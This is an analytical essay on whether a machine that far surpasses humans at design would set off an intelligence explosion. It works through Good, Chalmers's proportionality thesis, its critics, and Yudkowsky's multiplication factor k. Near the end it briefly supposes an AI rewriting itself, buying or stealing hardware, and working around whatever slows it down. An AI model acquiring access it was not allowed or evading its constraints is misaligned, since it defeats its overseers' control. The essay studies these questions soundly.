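# Is far surpassing humans at designing machines enough for an intelligence explosion, and how could the threshold be measured?

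## What did I. J. Good claim about machines that design machines?

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself. The term comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is mostly about memory, meaning and networks of artificial neurons, but it is famous for an argument made in two sentences near the start. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any human would also be far better at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

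Researchers still use Good's argument, and his phrase appears in the title of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### The argument of 1965

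Set out as steps, Good's two sentences and the one after them come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any man at designing machines.
4. So it could design "even better machines".
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
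6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good stated every step except the third, which follows from the definition and the premise about design. However, he did not specify what the "even better machines" would be better than. If he meant better than anything people can design, he was hardly adding to his definition. An explosion requires a new machine that is better than the one that designed it, and the definition compares that designer with people, not with its own successor. Presumably the missing premise is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a far better designer could improve on their work. Good comes close to saying this when he remarks that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers filled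 this gap with an explicit premise about design ability.

Good also moves from saying that a machine "could" design better machines to saying that an intelligence explosion "would" follow. He addresses only the machine's motive. He recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, "by acquiring new equipment". This does not address the possibility that the second machine might be only a little better than the first, and the third an even smaller improvement on the second.

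Good claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He was less certain about when that would happen, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute his conditional claim, since nobody has yet built such a machine.

### Two earlier versions

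Good had made the argument at least twice before, and the machine that sets off the explosion is a different one each time.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) claimed that once a machine is "good enough, say at a cost of $100,000,000", it will go to work on designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. "Good enough" evidently means able to design a better machine. He drew no comparison with people at this point, so the threshold depends only on what the machine can do. He added that a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it came near a "critical size". If so, the transition from no very good machines to a great many excellent ones would be very short. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

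The 1962 version, in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is more detailed. Good begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposes that its builders could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". At this stage, Good writes, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science. A note explains that "explosive" means "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

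In this version, Good also concedes that machines might reach a ceiling and turn out to be merely very useful for finding information and for other work that needs a large memory and modest intelligence. The famous two sentences leave out this doubt. In another note he wonders whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might have organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. If one did, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way through it, for the machines as well as for themselves. An editor's remark at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them.

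Between 1959 and 1965, Good's starting point for an intelligence explosion changed from a machine that is good enough, to one at about the level of a great scientist, to one that far surpasses everybody. He was equally confident of the explosion each time, which suggests that the word "far" mattered little to his argument. He claimed that a large lead over humans is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and his 1962 essay implies that a machine with hardly any lead over Newton would be enough.

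### What the wording leaves open

Good attached no number to "far". His papers are full of figures, but they measure other things.

Good comes closest to giving a figure for the machines' lead over people in a 1965 remark about cost. He grants that building a machine with only ordinary human attainments would be uneconomical, but says that if anyone could do it, then "at double the cost" the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. Like the small percentage that separates the baby from the baby Newton, this is an estimate of how soon a lead would follow once machines had drawn level with people, not of how large it would be. Good offers no calculation for either estimate.

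His other large numbers are less relevant. He estimates that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. He expects electronic components to switch perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but warns that the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast amount of work in parallel. He also suggests valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which an existing estimate put at £100,000 million or more. This does compare a machine with a very clever man, but in economic value, and a machine worth a million Keyneses need not be a million times better at anything. Good justifies the valuation by the better chance of survival that the machine would give the human race, and he calls even the sign of that value uncertain.

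Good gives no figures for the next machine, the one that the ultraintelligent machine designs. In 1962 he calls it "far more economical" but does not estimate how much cheaper it would be or how long it would take to design.

Good's phrase "any man however clever" compares the machine with individual people. But engineers mostly design complicated machines in teams, so a system could be better at design than any one of them and still be worse than a whole laboratory. Good wrote in 1962 that machines could communicate so closely as to act as one, while human committees must rely on speech, which is slow. Whether there was one machine or several would then be "a matter of definition". He did not return to the question of which group of humans the machine ought to surpass.

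The word "machines" is even less precise. A system that designed excellent turbines would satisfy the premise about design without causing an intelligence explosion, because turbines can't design machines. The explosion requires a machine that is good at designing machines that can themselves design. Good surely meant this, since in his 1962 essay the machine learns its own construction before it starts work. But in the same essay the main machines also design low-grade robots, and his 1965 premise covers the design of machines in general. A system might surpass every human at mechanical or electrical engineering but not at designing AI systems, or the reverse, so a test of one ability would be weak evidence about the other.

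In 1962, Good's "better" machine is both cheaper for what it does and larger, which are different improvements. A cheaper machine lets its owners run more copies of the same mind, while a larger one might solve problems that no number of copies could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar distinction for present-day AI research. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output AI delivers per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. With either kind of improvement, the process continues only if the new machine is also better at designing its successor. Good assumed it would be, perhaps because his ultraintelligent machine is better at everything.

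### Loops, bursts and explosions

Later writers called this process "recursive self-improvement", a phrase Good did not use in these passages. It means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase, and probably with inventing it, in work that extended Good's argument.

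People disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" covers. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI models to the improvement of models, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to a process that runs without humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last sense, describing full recursive self-improvement as a stage in which systems can build their own successors entirely. Cunningham (2026) records in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Jack Clark of Anthropic has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI speeds up the laboratories and the gains compound. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense already exists. Tadepalli notes that some version of the loop operates today and that AI companies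 report speedups in their own research. Evidence of recursive self-improvement in this broad sense does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

The loop can run through software or hardware. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and code, and developers use these to train better AI systems on the chips they already have. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two hardware loops, one in which AI improves the design of chips and one in which it improves their production, which includes building new factories. The software loop has the shortest delays, since one turn takes only as long as training a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest. A software intelligence explosion is one that needs only the software loop, with the stock of chips held fixed. If that loop is too weak by itself, an explosion could still come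 from software and chip design together, or from all three loops.

Good did not separate hardware from software, and his examples lean towards hardware. The machine of 1962 designs a "larger" successor, and the reluctant machine of 1965 improves itself by acquiring equipment. Whether people or the machine make that equipment, the pace of the loop depends on factories as well as intelligence. Some people now argue that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, which Good did not claim.

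Even if each machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, progress may not keep speeding up. Suppose the first machine doubles the pace of a laboratory's work. If every later machine doubles it again, the laboratory runs at 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times its original speed, which is an explosion. If each later machine adds only a tenth of what the previous one added, the laboratory runs at 2, 2.1, 2.11 and then 2.111 times its original speed, and it never reaches 2.12. That is a burst rather than an explosion, because almost all of the gain comes from the first machine.

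Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this sort a "growth spurt". For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, an AI system that perfects them can double their efficiency but can't improve it any further. They contrast this with a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They quote Good's sentence and object that the explosion may not follow from it, because good ideas may become harder to find, or because some input that AI cannot supply may hold up the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ordinary acceleration and a regime that amplifies itself.

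Good's own terms don't distinguish a large burst of progress from progress that keeps speeding itself up. In his 1962 note, he counted progress as explosive if it was far faster than any previous scientific progress, so a big enough burst would qualify. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that would reach infinity in finite time, a mathematical limit that is much stricter than what most people mean by the phrase. Good's conclusion depends on an intermediate condition, which is that each round of improvement makes the next one come faster without outside help.

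Good's argument leaves open whether even a very large lead over human designers is enough to keep improvements building on each other. It also leaves open how to measure that lead, because Good gave no scale for "far" and did not say which machines he meant or in what respect they had to be better.

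## Does being a better designer than humans mean being able to design a better designer?

Good's inference holds for one generation of machines because, as Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity*, a machine that designs better than humans can improve on anything humans designed, including itself. But humans did not design the second machine, so it may be far better than humans at design and still be unable to improve on itself. To continue the sequence, Chalmers needs a claim about how design ability grows with intelligence, and much of the dispute about Good's argument is over whether that claim is true.

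### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then short:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
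3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

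Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that engineers could in principle simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He defends the second premise by arguing that engineers will probably reach AI by an "extendible method", meaning one they can easily improve. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because although it creates human-level intelligence, nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation isn't either, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But engineers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

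The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI<sub>1</sub>, its creator AI<sub>0</sub>, and AI<sub>1</sub>'s lead in intelligence over AI<sub>0</sub> δ. AI<sub>1</sub> creates AI<sub>2</sub>, which is more intelligent than AI<sub>1</sub> by at least δ, and the sequence continues in the same way. If every system can create the next, and δ is a ratio, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The assumption that every system can create the next rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

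### Why a small lead would be enough

Chalmers also gives a formal version. Let G be a system's design ability, and let G′ be the highest G of any system it can create. His proportionality thesis is that if one system has δ times another's G, it also has at least δ times the other's G′.

Suppose humans have a G of 1 and create a machine with a G of 1.1. Then the G′ of humans is at least 1.1. The machine has 1.1 times the design ability of humans, so its G′ is at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. So it can create a machine with a G of 1.21, which can create one with a G of 1.331. After n generations, design ability is at least 1.1<sup>n</sup>.

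If being far beyond humans means a hundredfold increase, Chalmers's formula gives the number of generations as log<sub>δ</sub> 100. A machine twice as good as humans would need 7 generations, one 10% better would need 49, and one 1% better would need 463. Under proportionality, then, the size of the initial lead affects how many generations machines need to get far beyond humans, but not whether they get there.

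Chalmers points out that the thesis needs to hold for only one type of system and over a limited range, say a hundred generations, provided that this many gains add up to superintelligence. The sequence could even begin with a system well below human level, if it could create a significantly better successor that could do the same. Chalmers isn't sure that a system like this exists below human level, and considers humans the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way.

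### The same lead with two outcomes

Chalmers himself describes how proportionality might fail. Past a certain point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Here are the two cases side by side, with humans at 1:

| Generation | Gain of 10% every time | Gain halves every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.210 | 1.155 |
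| 3 | 1.331 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.611 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.594 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117.4 | 1.214 |

The first machine is 10% better than humans in both cases. With constant gains, the fiftieth machine is more than a hundred times as good as humans, but with halving gains, no machine ever gets more than about 21% above them. Every machine in the right-hand column is still better than the one that designed it, so an explosion requires more than each machine being able to design a better one.

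A bigger initial lead would not prevent the sequence in the right-hand column from levelling off. If the first machine were twice as good as humans and the later gains were 50%, 25% and so on, the sequence would level off at about 4.8 times the human level. If the first machine were only 1% better than humans but every later gain were also 1%, the sequence would pass that level within 160 generations and keep growing.

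Gains can also shrink without the sequence ever stopping. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by its generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), design ability would eventually pass any level, although it would take more than 600 generations just to double. So a critic needs to say how quickly returns diminish, not only that they do.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions exclude such a series, since they require each machine to beat its creator by at least the fixed amount δ. This keeps the argument valid, but the dispute is then about the premise that every machine can create a successor that much better than itself, which is false in McDermott's series. Chalmers fairly replied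 that McDermott had given no reason to think the premise is actually false, but Chalmers, who asserts it, needs a reason for it too. He admitted that his argument's success may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

McDermott's second objection concerns extendible methods. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that none exist in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. McDermott also complained more generally that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and that a small, finite extension is enough for this.

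The table counts generations, and converting them to years requires the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to its improved successor. Chalmers imagines a machine that works for two years, by its own clock, to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. If this continued, the generations would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them would fit into four years, though he notes that the laws of physics would prevent this. If the gain in intelligence halved each generation while speed kept doubling, four years would still fit an infinite number of generations, but the resulting machines would be extremely fast and only about a fifth more intelligent than people.

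Chalmers thinks this would be close to a singularity anyway. He says a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels beyond us. That may be right, and it is a reason to take speed seriously, but it doesn't support proportionality.

### A harder target

In Chalmers's argument, a better designer is one that can design something no human could. People often mean something easier to check, that the machine does a given design job faster or better than humans do. For example, Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a passage in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon expect that a feedback loop may begin once programmers have built an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Being faster or better at a given design job does not guarantee even the first step of that loop.

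Suppose human engineers take twelve months to get from system A to system B, which is 10% better. B designs AI systems four times as fast as the engineers, so it could repeat their work in three months. But B has to design a system C that is 10% better than B, which is harder because the engineers have already made the easiest improvements.

- If the new job is twice as hard as the old one, B finishes it in six months, and progress has sped up.
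- If it is four times as hard, B needs twelve months, and progress continues at the old pace.
- If it is eight times as hard, B needs two years, and progress has slowed down.

The engineers would have needed eight years for the hardest of these jobs, so B is four times as fast as humans in every case. A contest between B and the engineers on the same task can measure that factor of four, but not how much harder the next task is. The same question arises for C.

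In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives reasons to expect the next task to be harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easy fish first, and the ones left are harder to catch. In drug research, one of his examples, the American regulator approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that this fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so handing the research to machines won't make it go away. He allows that machines would cope better with one cause of the decline, the growing amount a researcher has to know.

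I think ideas do get harder to find, like fish in a pond, but how many are found also depends on who is looking. Thorstad's other main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet the doublings continued because the industry kept putting in more labour and capital. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, which it may well be when people have to supply the extra effort. In a self-improving loop the machines would supply it, and the dispute is over whether they could supply enough. Thorstad notes that several models by defenders of the singularity include diminishing research productivity. He also grants that it may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". But he claims that even a small decline becomes very large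 when it compounds over many cycles.

### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of his "structural obstacles". The others are that humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or might be just too limited to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds both unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. He also considers the worry that a designer who improves a system by small steps might get stuck at a point where every further small step makes it worse. He answers that a system can vary in so many ways that there is usually some way to keep improving it, and that an intelligent designer can move directly to a better design that is not a small step away.

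Chalmers argues against diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He says the gap in their design capacity was relatively small, but it made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". He infers that a 10% gain in intelligence might well produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

Thorstad finds two faults with this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics accept that proportionality may have held at some moment, but deny that it would continue to hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If we consider only design ability, it is unclear that Turing's machines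 had any, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person.

Both criticisms seem right. Another problem is that Turing and the average person faced the same task at the same time. Like the contest between B and the engineers, the comparison shows how much one designer's lead was worth on one task, but the proportionality thesis concerns a series of tasks.

Thorstad's own evidence is not conclusive either. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear performance gains. He also calculates that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the transistor count of the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible. But these figures measure the effect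 of more hardware, whereas proportionality is about the effect of a better designer. They also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a given lead in points always corresponds to the same odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers similarly concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his own argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

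Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than self-sustaining acceleration, namely that growth will remain exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and his reasons for doubting it include bottlenecks and physical limits. Most of what he says is consistent with an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then runs out.

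A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as one whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, because the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. A defender of Good can reply that machines don't have a fixed brain. I think this is a good reply, but it means the thesis needs support from facts about how machines can be improved, and Good's two sentences don't contain any.

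### Which ability has to grow?

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, rejects the argument at an earlier point, because he thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered his essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

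Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including the vast majority that have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads does well with one type of coin. A rule that learns the bias from previous tosses does nearly as well with that coin, and well with many others. A person can also notice when the tosses follow a repeating sequence, which the learning rule would miss. Each is more general than the one before, although none is good at everything. I think this is enough to answer the theorem.

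Chalmers can also make his argument without relying on general intelligence. He needs only a "self-amplifying" capacity, such as programming ability, whose increases bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. Other things we care about, such as scientific ability, would then grow only if they correlated with that capacity, and a lack of correlation is his second kind of obstacle. He leaves open how strong these correlations are. They can be indirect. For example, a better programmer may not be happier but might be better at creating happy systems.

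Chalmers's last kind of obstacle is defeaters, which would prevent systems from using a capacity they have. He thinks these are the most serious obstacles, and that the most likely defeaters are motivational. Humans might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors isn't in their interests.

### One machine against a civilisation

Chollet's most relevant objection is that no individual could create superhuman AI. As MIRI quotes him, he says it will be the work of "civilization as a whole", with its books, computers and mathematics, over a very long time. He concludes that such an AI could not develop an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can." Chalmers, by contrast, treats AI<sub>0</sub>, the creator, as a single system, and defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual. If Chollet is right, Good's inference fails in the first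 generation, because a machine can surpass every human without surpassing the civilization that built it.

Yudkowsky answers that a single agent can sometimes do better than a whole civilisation. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players' accumulated knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Humans combine their efforts inefficiently, partly because speech is slow, so a machine would not need the combined brainpower of a thousand people to outdo them.

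These examples refute the general principle that no single agent can get much further than a civilisation, but they are weaker evidence about AI design. Yudkowsky asks why building an AI should be different from winning at chess. One possible answer is that the rules of chess stay the same however good the players become. AlphaGo Zero's opponent did get stronger whenever it improved, because it played against itself, but it used a learning method designed by people and did not design a better one.

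Chollet also argues that recursive improvement is common and does not lead to explosions. Robots help manufacture better robots, and investors earn money they can reinvest, but he thinks such systems tend to improve linearly or level off. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

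In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which he says has grown exponentially because people found ways around bottlenecks. He agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow down a unified agent. The economy is a good counterexample to the claim that recursive systems never grow exponentially. But its growth has drawn on a growing population, so it doesn't show what a recursive system can do without more people.

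Yudkowsky then imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, and takes this as evidence that human brains do hold back AI research. I find that persuasive evidence of a bottleneck, but a one-time speedup of 50 times leads to an intelligence explosion only if the faster researchers can keep producing successors that improve on them by enough.

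## Is the threshold a lead over humans or a property of the improvement process?

Good's 1965 threshold is relative, since it requires a machine to far surpass any man. An absolute threshold describes the improvement process without reference to humans, for example that each round of gains is more than enough to produce the next. Good's 1959 machine, which only had to be good enough to design a better one, comes closer to an absolute threshold.

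Some definitions combine a lead over humans with a property of the improvement process. For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. A burst of self-improvement that took a program far past humans would meet this definition even if it then died out.

### Either threshold without the other

Suppose a company's AI system does AI research half as well as the company's best researchers, and the company can run 10,000 copies of it. If the copies find a way to double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, all looking for the next doubling. That doubling will probably be harder to find, but if the extra copies more than make up for the difficulty, it will take less time than the last one. Progress would then speed up even though each copy was still only half as good at AI research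 as the company's best researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes recent models of this kind. They start from AI that does research as well as a human, and they calculate total AI labour by multiplying computing power by software efficiency. Whether the loop accelerates then depends on returns to research (r), the modern form of the absolute threshold. The paper points out that this is an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. It treats the models as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

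A defender of relative thresholds can object that 10,000 copies, each half as good as a top researcher, can together do the work of up to 5,000 top researchers, so the company's AI does far surpass its staff. This is fair, but the lead belongs to the whole collection of copies, and its size depends on how many chips the company owns. The example also assumes that the copies can do every kind of work the loop needs. If none of them can do some essential step, running 20,000 copies instead of 10,000 won't help.

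A machine could also be far better than any human and yet soon run out of improvements. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out an argument for this outcome, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". According to this argument, each equal step in performance on most interesting tasks takes exponentially more computing power, so w units of work yield a return of only log w. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.91. If the machine adds that return to its 1,000 units and tries again, it gets 6.915, and the third return is larger than the second by less than 0.00001. A machine that did a thousand times as much work would get 13.8, only twice the return, and would level off just as quickly.

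In the scenario for this argument, people can build AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such AIs achieve only logarithmically more than one does, and human workers are cheaper. Yudkowsky offers this as one of several possible positions, not as a forecast.

### Critical sizes

Turing (1950) proposed an absolute threshold before Good proposed his relative one. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, and he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Similarly, an idea presented to a "subcritical" mind produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a supercritical mind may turn it into a whole theory. Turing thought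 that most human minds are subcritical, that a "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and that animal minds are definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

Turing's threshold is one new idea produced for each idea received, and it is the same for people and machines. If he was right that some people are above it and others below, a machine could outdo most people and still be subcritical. He did not claim to have proved anything, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". His ratio also measures ideas rather than improvements, and a mind can keep producing theories without getting better at producing them.

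Von Neumann's threshold is about machines that build machines. In lectures from 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he noted that two opposite conclusions both seem obvious. One is that each generation should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for the assembly. The other is that complexity can be maintained or even increase, because living things reproduce and today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

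He concluded that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves, but that above it construction "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds.

Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), an earlier lecture, explains how an automaton can build others that are no simpler than itself. One component builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes. A second copies the instructions. A third runs the first two in turn, then puts the copied instructions into the new machine. If the instructions describe all three components, the automaton builds a duplicate of itself, including the instructions. If they also describe another machine, it builds that too, and all the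 automaton's descendants inherit any change to that part of the instructions.

However, this automaton does not design anything. Von Neumann says that it can build something larger and more complex than itself, but only from correspondingly larger instructions. In nature, such instructions come from random changes and natural selection. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that he thought self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it. According to the notes, his real aim was to find the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. The first organisms that could evolve had passed that threshold without any intelligence, and their descendants took billions of years to become intelligent. Good's argument needs a machine that can also write better instructions than the ones it started with.

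Von Neumann also could not say exactly where his threshold of "complication" lay. He used the word to mean the capacity to do difficult and involved things, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to define or measure it.

### The multiplication factor

In a nuclear pile, the threshold has an exact value. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and the pile is critical when k passes 1. Yudkowsky calls this the return on investment for neutrons and looks for its counterpart in AI, which is how much further improvement each improvement produces when the AI reinvests it. Suppose that the first gain is 1 unit and that every later round yields k times the gain of the round before:

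| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 100 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 137,796 | none |

When k is 0.9, the gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total approaches a limit of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. As with the halving gains that Chalmers considered, a larger first gain would raise this limit but not remove it. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The two cases are hard to tell apart in early rounds, because after ten rounds the total gains for a k of 0.99 and a k of 1.01 differ by less than 10%.

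In practice, k would probably change from round to round. It might start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements ran out, which would end the acceleration. Or it might gradually rise towards 1, as in the earlier sequence of slowly shrinking gains that never levels off. So even an accurate measurement of k in one round would not be enough to predict how far the process goes.

People can also keep a subcritical loop going. If human researchers add one unit of gain in every round and k is 0.9, the gain per round climbs to 10 units and stays there. AI progress is then ten times as fast as the researchers could manage without the loop, but it would fade if they stopped. Progress can therefore be ten times faster even when k is below 1.

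The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, went through this stage. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off after each pull. After the last pull, k was 1.0006 and the number kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The pile grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946. If they had reached 1.0006 on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an AI loop that passes 1 only with the help of better chips will grow at the pace of chip factories.

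Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence explosion" for a "prompt" k significantly above 1, where an AI can reinvest its gains on short timescales without waiting for new factories. For example, it might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to more hardware. His argument for expecting this starts from human evolution, where going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also improved these brains from outside, so their history is evidence about how hard brains are to improve, but not about whether a brain could do the improving.

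Fermi calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. He could do so because he understood uranium atoms, and Yudkowsky says that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly so well. Yudkowsky hopes only to work out whether k for AI is well below 1, slightly above it or far above it. He also says he isn't arguing by analogy, since a pile of bricks won't push an absorbing rod back out, but an AI might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down.

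### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates two things that k combines. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, gives his equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

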